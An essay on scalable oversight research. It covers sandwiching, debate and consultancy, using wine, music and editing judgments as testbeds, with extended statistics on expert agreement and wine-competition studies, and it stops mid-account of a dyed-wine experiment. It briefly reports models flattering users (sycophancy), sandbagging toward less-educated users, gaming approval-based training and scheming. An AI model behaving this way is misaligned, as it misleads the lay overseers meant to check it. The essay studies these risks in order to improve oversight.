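# Wine, music, chess and literary judgment as tests of how non-experts can oversee more capable AI

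## How oversight is tested on work the overseer cannot judge

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. Checking whether a supervisor reached the right answer requires someone who knows it, but in the cases that worry researchers most, nobody does. Researchers therefore test oversight on cases where the supervisor doesn't know the answer but someone else does. Medicine, law and programming can supply such cases, and perhaps wine tasting, music, chess commentary, fiction and editing can too.

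Suppose a reader with no training in editing must pick the better of two edited versions of a paragraph. A language model recommends the second version on the grounds that, for example, its rhythm is tighter and its last image stronger. Whether or not the reader finds these reasons persuasive, they have little to check them against. Three professional editors have already compared the two versions, but the reader doesn't learn their answer until after choosing. If readers agree with the editors more often with the model's help than without it, the help worked, at least for paragraphs like these. The reader is a lay judge, a person who must evaluate work in a field they have no training in. The editors' answer is the reference verdict, against which the experimenters score the lay judge.

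### Why approval is a poor teacher here

Developers use human approval to shape much of a language model's behaviour. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This is sensible when the people comparing can tell good work from bad, but otherwise the training signal contains only what they can notice. A lay reader who enjoys vivid adjectives will reward them both where a paragraph needs them and where any editor would cut them, so the model isn't trained to tell the difference. A trick that raises approval without raising quality also earns as much reward as a real improvement, and it is often easier to find.

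This can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best, so it could give plausible answers with errors nobody spots. Stiennon and colleagues saw a mild version of this in 2020 when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. If they pushed too hard towards predicted approval, the summaries became repetitive and strange. Anyone could see that those summaries were bad, so the researchers added a penalty to hold the model back, but nobody involved in the training would notice the problem with the two paragraphs.

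There is also some older evidence that a model's answers can get worse when its user appears to know less. Willison (2023) relayed a description of two behaviours that Perez and colleagues had named in 2022: sycophancy, where a model flatters the user's stated beliefs, and sandbagging, where a model becomes more likely to endorse a common misconception when the user seems less educated. Those models are now several years old and the pattern may have changed since, but it is a concern here because a lay judge is by definition the less educated user.

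### The sandwich

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed studying the problem with existing models. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, had been trained on far more medical writing than any one doctor had read, along with a great deal that was outdated or uninformed, and it did not reliably give the good information. In her proposed test, people with no medical training would try to get good advice from the model, and doctors would then judge whether they had succeeded. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability sits between that of its overseers and that of the experts who check the result. The same method could be used with people who can't code overseeing a model that can, or people who know only one of two languages overseeing a model that translates between them.

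*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental programme with three roles. The non-experts understand what the task is and want to do it well, but lack some of the skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to supervise a model doing it. The model has most or all of the skill and knowledge the task requires, but does much worse than the experts when simply asked to do it. The experts are fully able to oversee the task and try in good faith to do so, and their verdict represents the best supervision anyone could provide.

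Work then proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts use some aid to try to get the model to perform well, and they keep trying until they are convinced it has. The experts see the result only after that, and they compare it with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' scores to improve the aid, then run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any aid of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

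In the editing case, the inner loop is the reader questioning the model about the two paragraphs, perhaps asking it to defend the version it rejected. In the outer loop, a research team finds that readers agreed with the editors too rarely and redesigns the conversation. The team's goal is an aid that lets readers complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, because nobody will be there to correct them once the work is beyond every expert. Showing that readers improved is only part of the result, since Bowman and colleagues also ask that the non-experts build justified confidence, which means knowing when they have succeeded.

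Their own first experiment was a reduced version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. People working with the model did better than either the model or the people alone. Most of the fields discussed here have no such answer key, although chess is a partial exception.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

The aid in the inner loop can be as simple as a chat window, but researchers are mostly interested in more structured aids.

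In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a game for training AI systems, hoping that the true answer would win when both sides play well.

In consultancy, the judge talks with and questions a single adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Michael and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and compares it to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

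A critique is a written account of a work's flaws, meant to help the judge. A model can write it, and in some proposals people then supervise that model with the help of further critiques.

Debate is useful for sandwiching because experimenters need a model that sometimes misleads, and a well-behaved model may not do so on its own. In a debate, one side has to make the best case it can for the wrong paragraph, so the judge faces capable misdirection even when the underlying model is normally helpful.

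### What a field has to provide

A field can serve as a test only if the model is capable of the task. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable if modest further training, or a few good examples in the prompt, would get it to perform well. If the model lacks that ability, the lay judge cannot draw it out, and a failed experiment would show only that the model was weak. Wine is a doubtful case because a language model cannot taste it and must work from what people have written or measured.

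Lay judges must also fail when they work alone, which is hard to ensure. Bowman's team recruited five people for each of two tasks, specialised exam questions and questions about a short story. In each group, one person working unaided did far better than the others, scoring 84% against 57% for the other four on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the story questions. Both outscored the model's best result, and the team left them out of the analysis because they already had the knowledge the model was meant to supply. This problem is probably worse in hobby fields. Plenty of people with no credentials have spent twenty years listening closely to string quartets, and recruiters may not identify them from a form.

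The test also needs a reference verdict that people trust. Irving and Askell list nine properties they would want in a task for testing debate, starting with a known true answer and plausible false ones, and they admit that these two conflict. When a question has a firmly established answer, the wrong answers tend to look silly. For debates between experts, they would accept a question whose answer the two debaters, or their field, agree on. They call this approximate truth and think it is good enough for informative experiments.

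The experts must stay out of the test until the end. Bowman's team reads this strictly, so the non-experts may not use expert help of any kind, including anything experts have already written. A rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring a work) would break the rule if editors had drawn it up for the readers to use. The rule is strict because an aid that depends on leaked expert knowledge will stop working when the experts have nothing left to contribute. Some leakage still seems hard to avoid, since the researchers see the experts' scores in each round of the outer loop and adjust the aid accordingly. Testing the final version on new items would at least show whether they had tuned it to the old ones.

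Irving and Askell also require that the judge be able to check something, either by looking it up or by recognising it as true once somebody presents it. This requirement matters a great deal for questions of taste. Their counterexample is a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. Arguing doesn't help there, because the judge has no way to catch the liar. They contrast this with a toy game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player can force the disagreement into smaller and smaller regions until one pixel settles it, and in informal play the honest player usually won. It is unclear whether an argument about two paragraphs is more like the photograph or the coin. The lay reader can see every word of both versions, but that only helps if the reader recognises a slack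 sentence when someone points it out.

### Models in place of people

Sandwiching with real people is slow because each item can take a participant tens of minutes and a full study takes weeks to set up. Artificial sandwiching replaces the layperson with a weak model, which cuts the wait for a new result to hours. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only a few pages at a time might question one that has read the whole book.

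Using a weak model in place of a human overseer gives nobody practice with humans, and it also creates a second problem. If the weak and strong models share a goal and differ only in ability, the weak model's best policy is to ask for the answer and accept it, which leaves no oversight to study. Experimenters therefore have to create a conflict, usually by instructing one model to argue for something false. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Two strong models answer each question independently, and the experiments keep only the questions on which they disagree, so the weaker judge has a dispute to settle without either model being told to disagree. The study then compares ordinary debate, where each side defends a fixed position, with a protocol in which the two models try to work out the truth together.

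The worry is greater in fields of taste, where a small language model and a layperson are ignorant in different ways. The model may have read thousands of wine reviews and still reason badly about them, whereas the layperson has read none but can taste the wine. An aid that helps one may therefore not help the other.

The sandwich design remains in use, often in a mixed form. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to people who want a website but cannot say precisely what it should do. The system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options at each one, or to answer "don't know" or "don't care". It then produces a requirements document, which is scored by the share of the user's actual requirements it meets. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, that share rose from 0.359 after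 free-form chat to 0.554 with the tree. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gain was much smaller, from 0.565 to 0.618. In the main test, which covered 37 cases, one model played the user and another did the scoring, though the team also ran sessions with real users and had people judge some of the finished websites. For a reference verdict, the team derived each user's supposed wishes from a real website before the session began. That method is not available to someone who wants to know which of two paragraphs is better.

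### Why taste looked promising, and what it takes for granted

Irving and Askell had already suggested drawing on expertise beyond science and law. It could include hobbies, local customs, sports or anything else the judge doesn't know, and this wider range would make it easier to find willing debaters.

Skill in judging wine, music, chess or literature takes years to develop, so an afternoon's briefing will not make a lay judge an expert. Asterisk's *Is Wine Fake?* describes the Master Sommelier examination, in which candidates taste six wines blind and must name each one's grape, year and place of origin, ideally down to the vineyard. About 92% fail, and the task is too exacting for anyone to pass by luck.

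The answers are also hard to look up. In many factual fields, a layperson with a search engine learns enough within minutes to judge an answer, so experimenters have to restrict what participants know. Bowman's team did so for the story questions by giving people five minutes with a text of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Experimenters need no time limit for people who cannot tell a good edit from a bad one, and this sort of ignorance looks more like the one researchers expect to face with very capable AI. Some of the work researchers would like to hand to AI also resembles taste. For example, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) score models on judging AI safety research proposals by comparing their verdicts with the preferences of experienced researchers.

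These tests assume that experts in these fields agree with one another and that laypeople cannot see what the experts see.

The Asterisk article that describes the sommeliers' examination also notes that blind tastings have cast doubt on whether professionals judge wines consistently. If the three editors would often split two to one, a lay reader whom the experimenters mark as wrong may simply have sided with the third editor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that experts will also differ on some pieces of hard research, whereas current oversight methods assume that one person can judge each piece of a task clearly and correctly. Its example is deciding how much a given experiment should count as evidence on whether an AI system is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own aims. It leaves open how common such pieces are in alignment research. A field whose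 experts sometimes disagree may therefore be a closer match to the real problem but a worse way to measure progress on it.

The assumption about laypeople can fail in two ways. They may already see most of what the experts see, so an aid can add little. Or they may be unable to see it even when someone shows them, in which case an honest adviser and a dishonest one look alike and the judge can only defer or guess. Tacit knowledge, which people use in judging but cannot fully put into words, makes the second failure more likely. An editor who is sure that one paragraph is better but can't say why would give an honest advocate very little to show the judge. Experimenters could check a field for both problems before paying for a full study by scoring one group of lay judges working alone and a separate group after an expert had walked them through the same items.

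## How much expert agreement a test needs

If the three editors split two to one on a few items, it does little harm to an experiment, but if they split this way on most items, a lay reader's score is largely luck. The acceptable amount of disagreement depends on its cause and on how many experts the experimenters can afford.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which obstetricians sort the same 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. Two of them, A and C, divide the traces like this:

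| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 17 of the 20, or 85%. Some of that would happen even if neither looked at the traces. A calls 30% of them abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. If both gave out labels at random at those rates, they would both say "abnormal" 13.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.45) and both say "normal" 38.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.55), which makes 52% by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was available above chance:

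kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Two magazine editors who each reject 92% of submissions at random will agree about 85% of the time, as the obstetricians did, but their kappa will be zero. When judges choose the better of two pieces shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. The 63% agreement between two experts used in the examples below therefore gives a kappa of only 0.26.

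With more than two judges, researchers usually average agreement over all the pairs, and one unusual judge can change the result a lot. Four of the five obstetricians in the example agree with one another 88% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.75. The fifth calls traces abnormal nearly twice as often as the others, and including that doctor lowers the figures to 73% and 0.45. The example also has only twenty traces, so the 95% confidence interval around the 0.45 is wide, from 0.22 to 0.67. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that five observers would each need to judge at least 121 traces to estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. A kappa from two dozen wines or stories deserves the same caution.

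Judges often give scores instead of choosing, and the usual measure of their agreement is then the intraclass correlation (ICC). *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. In the paper's simplest model, a score is the average for all items, plus the amount by which this item's true quality differs from that average, plus an error. If the true quality of a set of stories varies as much as the judges' errors do, the ICC is 0.5. If removing the obviously weak and obviously brilliant stories then cuts the true variance to a quarter, the ICC falls to 0.2, even though the judges are as careful as before.

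The same is largely true of kappa, so neither number is a fixed property of a group of experts. An agreement of 0.4 among music critics means little unless we know what they were listening to. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the ICC for a single rating of an essay ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 in the test data, depending on the essay's topic.

Some judges are also harsher than others. A judge who gives every story two points less than a colleague does ranks the stories identically but never gives the same score. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting two versions of the ICC in that situation, one that counts the harshness as error and one that ignores it. The second version is the relevant one when judges only have to pick the better of two pieces.

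Self-consistency applies the same measures to one judge who unknowingly sees the same item twice. It helps separate wavering from real differences of opinion. Suppose two experts agree with each other 63% of the time and each repeats their own verdict 80% of the time, which gives kappas of 0.26 and 0.60. If the wavering is random, the two experts' settled opinions would match at a kappa of 0.26 / 0.60 = 0.43, or about 72% raw agreement. Asking each expert many times could raise their agreement to that level but no higher. If the experts repeated their own verdicts only 63% of the time, wavering would explain all of the disagreement, and asking one expert repeatedly would be as good as hiring several.

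### What agreement is evidence of

These numbers all measure reliability, which is whether verdicts repeat, and not validity, which is whether they are right. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out that a rule that gives every item the same label is perfectly consistent, and that a more sensible-looking rule can be consistently wrong. Whether agreement among critics is evidence of validity depends on why they agree, and there are two quite different accounts of that.

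On one account, experts agree because they detect something real that most people miss. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. The company laughs at both. When somebody empties the barrel, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

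The kinsmen in Hume's story agreed that the wine was good but named different faults in it, and both were right. An experimenter who asked them to name the fault would have measured zero agreement. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but the bystanders would have been harder to convince. An experimenter working with fiction is in roughly that position, with no comparable way to check the experts' judgments.

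Hume offers the "joint verdict" of good critics in place of the key. These are people with strong sense, a delicate taste, long practice, wide comparison and no prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* sets out the standard objection. If we recognise good critics by their liking for the best art, the definition is circular. If we recognise them by the five qualities, we have to judge whether each critic's taste is delicate enough, which raises the same problem. Hume replies that who has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This reply seems fair for practice, which an experimenter can check from a CV, but weaker for delicacy, which may be what is in dispute.

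Hume also didn't expect good critics to agree about everything. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought no standard could settle which preference is right. Scholars disagree about what the critics' joint verdict is in such cases. Some read his true critics as ideal judges who never differ. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues instead that the joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these blameless differences, not because the critics converge. If so, the correct reference verdict is sometimes a split one, and a lay reader who sides with the minority in such a case hasn't made a mistake.

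The other account is that experts agree because they had the same training. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984), in *Distinction*, cites surveys in which people's preferences in literature, painting and music closely follow their level of education and, less strongly, their social origin. He treats looking at a painting as decoding, and says people mostly pick up the code through long contact with works of art, without learning explicit rules. He thinks that even professional valuers usually cannot state their criteria. One of his examples, from the historian Michael Baxandall, is the patrons of fifteenth-century Italy, who judged paintings partly by how expensive the colours were, with gold and ultramarine at the top. Those patrons might have agreed with one another closely enough for an excellent kappa, but few critics today would accept their verdicts.

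Agreement that depends on education may still reflect real quality, just as radiologists need training to see tumours that are really there. But agreement alone cannot show whether experts are detecting quality or repeating what they were taught. Hume relied on survival across cultures, noting that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. That is better evidence than agreement within one profession, though many of Homer's readers in Paris and London went to schools that taught them to admire him. Experimenters can get clearer evidence by comparing experts who trained in separate traditions, or by damaging a good paragraph in a known way and checking whether editors notice.

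For some experiments, it doesn't matter much which account is true. The experimenters have a piece of information that the lay judge lacks, and under either account they can measure whether an aid gets it across. The difference matters more for debate, because the honest advocate needs something in the paragraph to point to. Hume thought there often was something, and wrote that many people have only a faint perception of beauty when left to themselves but can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. If Bourdieu is closer to the truth, the judge would need years of reading before pointing could help, and an honest advocate could do little more than report what trained people prefer.

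There is some recent evidence that people can agree on qualities that language models have trouble putting into words. For about 1,200 concepts, Spangher and colleagues had one model label texts and a second model try to work out the rule from the labels. Models seemed unlikely ever to work out some concepts, such as "comic voice", however capable they became, and many of these concerned identity and awareness of social groups. Yet humans showed at least moderate agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. So even when editors agree well, a model's written explanation may not convey what they see to anyone else.

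### What noise does to an experiment

Assume for now that every pair of paragraphs has a correct verdict, which nobody can look up. On the shared-training account, it can simply be whatever most of the profession would say. Each expert matches it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 63% of the time, p is about 0.755. (A p of 0.245 fits equally well, since experts who are usually wrong agree just as often as experts who are usually right. The experimenters have to assume that theirs are better than chance.)

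Now let a lay judge be right with probability q, and score the judge against one expert. The judge gets a point when both are right and also when both are wrong:

score = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

A perfect judge scores only 75.5%. A lay judge exactly as good as the experts scores 63%, which looks poor to anyone who doesn't know how often the experts agree with each other. If an aid raises lay judges from 60% correct to 70%, their measured scores rise from 55.1% to 60.2%, so the test captures only about half of the gain.

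Detecting a smaller gain takes a larger experiment. With a perfect reference verdict, detecting the rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 judgments with the aid and 350 without it, given the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a two-sided test at the 5% level. With one expert as the reference, it takes about 1,470 of each. At twenty minutes a judgment, the total rises from about 230 hours of lay judges' time to 980. These figures assume that the judgments are independent. If a hundred readers all judge the same fifteen pairs, they supply 1,500 judgments, but a mistake in any one reference verdict affects a hundred of them.

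The score formula multiplies any true gain by 2p − 1, which in this model is the square root of kappa. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the measured gain, so it is roughly proportional to one over kappa. An experiment in a field with a kappa of 0.5 needs about twice as many judgments as one with a perfect answer key, and at a kappa of 0.1 it needs about ten times as many. With enough judgments, a test can work at any kappa above zero, provided the experts' errors really are independent.

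### What a panel can repair

The obvious remedy is to ask more experts. If each expert is right 75.5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 90%.

| Reference verdict | How often it is right | How a true rise from 60% to 70% appears | Judgments per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 75.5% | 55.1% to 60.2% | about 1,470 |
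| Majority of three | 85% | 57.0% to 64.0% | about 765 |
| Majority of five | 90% | 58.0% to 66.1% | about 570 |
| Perfect answer key | 100% | 60% to 70% | about 350 |

A panel of five experts per item will often cost less than another 900 lay judgments per arm, because researchers can reuse the experts' verdicts in both arms and for every later version of the aid.

When experts give scores, the experimenters can average them, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be. If r is the reliability of one judge, measured by the ICC, then the reliability of the average of k judges is

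kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored answers to questions about recovery from spinal surgery. For accuracy, the ICC of a single rater was 0.25. The formula gives 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5 for the average of three raters, as the study reports. Reaching 0.8 would take twelve raters.

The formula is also reasonably accurate for larger groups. *Better Together* had people rate written intelligence reports and found a reliability of 0.498 for the average of two raters. From that figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen, and the study found 0.608 and 0.897. The first few extra raters help much more than the later ones.

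### Shared mistakes and the temptation to filter

Independence is a strong assumption for experts who went to the same schools and read the same books. Suppose that every expert is wrong on one item in ten, perhaps because the worse paragraph is longer and they all mistake length for depth. On the other nine items, they judge independently and are right about 71% of the time. Two experts still agree on 63% of items, as before, but each expert is now right only 64% of the time. A majority of five is right 77% of the time instead of 90%, and even a much larger panel can't exceed 90%, because all the experts are wrong on the same tenth of the items.

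The experimenters would have trouble detecting the shared mistake from the votes, because all five experts agree on about 27% of items with it and about 25% if their errors are independent. Averaged scores have the same weakness, because the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that judges' errors are independent. If every judge overrates long stories, length counts as part of true quality under the formula, and adding judges makes the scores more precise without removing the bias. Lay readers may also like long stories, and they would then get credit for it.

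A panel from several schools or countries may therefore be a better reference than a uniform panel, even though its kappa is lower. Some of the agreement in a uniform panel may come from its members' shared habits.

Another response to disagreement is to keep only the items on which the experts are unanimous, a choice that also comes up with AI safety research proposals. This is a very effective way to remove wrong answers if the experts' errors are independent, because five experts who are each right 75.5% of the time are almost never all wrong together. It backfires when the experts share a mistake. The items that fool everyone are 10% of the original set, but they all pass the filter and make up more than a third of what is left.

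Filtering also changes what the test measures. Hume observed that people defend the equality of tastes when two works are close in quality, but not when someone ranks the minor poet John Ogilby beside Milton. Requiring experts to be unanimous tends to keep the lopsided comparisons and remove the close ones. Suppose half the items are easy, with experts right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with experts right 60% of the time. Five experts will be unanimous on about 77% of the easy items and 9% of the hard ones, so the filtered test is 90% easy. If unaided lay judges get 80% of the easy items right and guess on the hard ones, their true accuracy rises from 65% to 77% without any help. That leaves less room for an aid to show an effect, and the remaining items are less like the work people would want help with.

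The two versions may really be equally good in some of the discarded items, and dropping those loses nothing, but experimenters can't identify them from the votes alone. They can instead keep every item and report lay judges' scores separately for the unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two items. This requires no extra judgments and shows whether an aid helps only where the experts found the choice easy.

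## Wine tasting

An experimenter can easily serve a judge the same wine again without the judge knowing, because one bottle fills several glasses. Researchers have done this at wine competitions to measure judges' self-consistency, which was poor. Prominent critics agree with one another rather better, though they often know which wine they are drinking.

### Medals at competitions

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested between 65 and 70 judges a year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight (a set tasted in one sitting) of 30 wines, which included three glasses of the same wine poured from one bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. Judges were more consistent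 about wines they disliked than about those they liked.

Keeping three glasses in one group is a demanding standard. A judge who puts a wine in its usual group 70% of the time will do so three times in a row only about a third of the time. But a third is well above 10%, and a wine being near the line between two medals would not explain a swing from bronze to gold.

In *Wine competitions are they a hoax*, one of the competition's judges replied that competitions use panels because nobody is infallible over 30 or more wines. Averaging removes errors that judges don't share. But if panels removed enough of these errors, a wine that won gold at one competition should be more likely than others to win gold at the next.

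Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, examined the results for more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 that entered more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold, and 84% of those gold medallists won no award in at least one other competition. The 84% figure overstates the inconsistency, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, about 75% of the gold medallists that entered five competitions won nothing in at least one of the others. That would happen if each wine had a 29% chance of winning nothing at each of the other four, which might be true of a fairly good wine.

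More damagingly, winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning gold at another. A lottery that gave every wine a 15% chance of gold at each of four competitions would produce much the same pattern, with 48% of wines winning at least one.

Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's contest, called the idea that everything is chance "hogwash" and said his contest chose judges for their skill. Joe Roberts, a wine blogger and certified wine educator, objected more specifically, telling the Los Angeles Times that Hodgson had lumped well-designed contests with the rest, which made a meaningful gold medal look random. The arithmetic partly supports him. If four of the 13 competitions were good, only 6 of the 78 possible pairings would match one good competition with another, so any agreement between those four could easily be hidden in the overall results.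 Roberts conceded that consumers have no way to find out which competitions are good.

Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, wasn't surprised by the results. She thought the judges had too little training in sensory perception to give repeatable verdicts. Hodgson partly blamed the task. According to Chow Bella, he said some tasters may have exceptional abilities when they taste by themselves, but he thought judging a hundred wines at once was beyond anyone.

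Whether a judge is consistent also depends on how researchers define consistency. UC Davis summarises a separate study that measured how consistently expert tasters scored wines and how well they could tell them apart. Judges count as reliable in that study if their best and worst wines stay at the top and bottom the second time, even if the scores change. A judge who tires and marks every wine down would pass that test but award different medals. The lower scores wouldn't matter in an experiment where experts only pick the better of two glasses.

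### Critics who can see the label

Ashton argues in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) that experts need to be consistent in their own judgments and to agree with each other. The paper compares wine judging on both measures with six other fields, including medicine, clinical psychology and auditing. Luxen notes in *Consensus between Ratings of Red Bordeaux Wines by Prominent Critics* (2018) that wine research has mostly found low levels of both, but the critics of Bordeaux are an exception. Ashton's *Is There Consensus Among Wine Quality Ratings of Prominent Critics?* (2013) covered six of these critics over the 2004 to 2010 vintages and concentrated on wines that all six had rated. Luxen re-examined those vintages and added those from 2011 to 2016.

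*An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* covers 853 wines from Washington and California and reports moderately high correlations between most pairs of US publications, similar to those Ashton found for Bordeaux.

Agreement was lower in *The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics*, where four critics had all scored the same 258 wines. The average correlation between two critics was 0.435. If their scores follow a bell curve, two critics would prefer the same wine in a random pair about 64% of the time. This is close to the 63% in the earlier example, so one of these critics would be about as noisy a reference as the single expert there. Averaging all four critics' scores gives a much better reference, with a reliability of 0.75.

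Critics who publish scores might agree more than competition judges do partly because many of them know which wine they are tasting, along with its reputation and price. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) cites experiments in which people enjoyed the same wine more when they thought it cost more. It also cites a test in which people who were told that a beer contained vinegar before they tasted it rated it lower than people who were told afterwards, so the information seems to have changed the taste itself and not only the score. Critics can also read one another's reviews. Ratings by Robert Parker, long the most influential American critic, raised the price of Bordeaux wines, and that price could then shape what the next critic expected.

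Other reasons are unrelated to labels. A critic may taste fewer wines at a time than a competition judge, or have more experience with one region. The wines may also vary more in quality, which raises any correlation even if the critics are no more careful.

Some publications in the American study taste blind and others don't, and the study found no relation between agreement and blinding policy. If labels caused most of the agreement, the blind publications should agree less, so it's unlikely that critics agree only because they read the same labels. This is weaker evidence than an experiment in which the same critics score the same wines with and without seeing the labels. A critic who tastes blind may still know the region and vintage, for example.

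Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than error. *Wine experts' rating* (Cardebat and Livat, 2016) treats wine as a cultural good about which experts have different tastes, and suggests that drinkers can look for an expert whose taste matches their own. The Australian study also models each critic's preferences. An experimenter who accepts this view could ask lay judges which wine a named critic preferred, without having to decide which wine is better.

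### What untrained drinkers notice

Goldstein's team collected 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States, in which 506 volunteers tried 523 wines priced from $1.65 to $150. Neither the taster nor the person pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great before discussing it. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

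The untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less. With ratings converted to a 100-point scale, they rated a wine about four points lower if it cost ten times as much, while trained tasters rated it about seven points higher. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine was not (p = 0.095). Trained tasters also rated cheap wine lower than untrained tasters did, and in the model the two groups' ratings are equal at about $26 a bottle.

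These effects are small. Price and training together explained about half a percent of the variation in ratings. Price is also a doubtful measure of quality, especially if critics help to set it. The study does suggest that untrained drinkers may like different things from experts, rather than just perceiving less of what experts perceive. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether the experts acquired their taste or took up wine training because they already had unusual palates.

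They also describe three experiments by Weil that tested whether tasters could tell wines apart. Tasters received three glasses, two of them containing the same wine, and had to find the odd one out. 41% succeeded when the wines came from a celebrated vintage and a poor one, and 40% succeeded when the wines were a producer's reserve and regular bottlings. Guessing would give 33%. In both of these comparisons, one wine cost roughly ten times as much as the other. Tasters who found the odd glass were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the more expensive one.

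That last result is less informative than it looks. If 40% answer correctly when a third would do so by luck, only about 10% can taste the difference, and the other 30% guessed well. Even if everyone who could taste the difference preferred the reserve, only about 62% of those who answered correctly would prefer it, assuming the guessers split evenly.

Weil's third experiment matters more for oversight because it gave tasters an expert's help. About half found the odd glass, and Weil then asked them to match a critic's description to the right wine. About half of those matched it correctly, no better than guessing. By the same arithmetic, about half of the tasters who found the odd glass could really tell the wines apart. If the description had worked for everyone who could, about 75% of the matches would have been correct. So the description seems not to have helped even people who could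 taste the difference. An honest adviser who wrote like a wine critic would have given these judges almost nothing they could check.

### White wine dyed red

*The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001) reports the best-known experiment on suggestion in wine tasting. In the first session, 54 tasters smelled a white and a red Bordeaux, listed words for their odours, and said which wine showed each odour more strongly. A week later they repeated the comparison using their own lists, but both glasses held the white wine, one of them dyed red. They generally gave the dyed wine the words they had used for the red, such as raspberry and blackcurrant, and dropped the words they had used for the white.

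The tasters were undergraduates studying winemaking, and nobody asked them whether the wine was red, although some popular versions of the story have experts mistaking white wine for red. The students had to choose one of two glasses for every word, so a student who smelled raspberry in neither might reasonably have picked the red one. The dye may not have been perfectly neutral either. In a separate check, 50 people tried to pick out the dyed wine by the odd-one-out method and succeeded in 120 of 300 trials. Guessing would give about 100, and 120 or more would come up by luck only about once in a hundred such tests, but Morrot and colleagues took the result to mean that nobody could tell the difference.

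Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, ran a more careful version with 29 New Zealand experts, including winemakers, wine judges and critics. Each expert chose two words to describe a Chardonnay and two to describe a Pinot Noir. They then smelled both wines again, along with the Chardonnay dyed red and the Chardonnay tinted gold, in clear and black glasses. They rated how strongly each of the four words applied to every sample, from absent to extreme.

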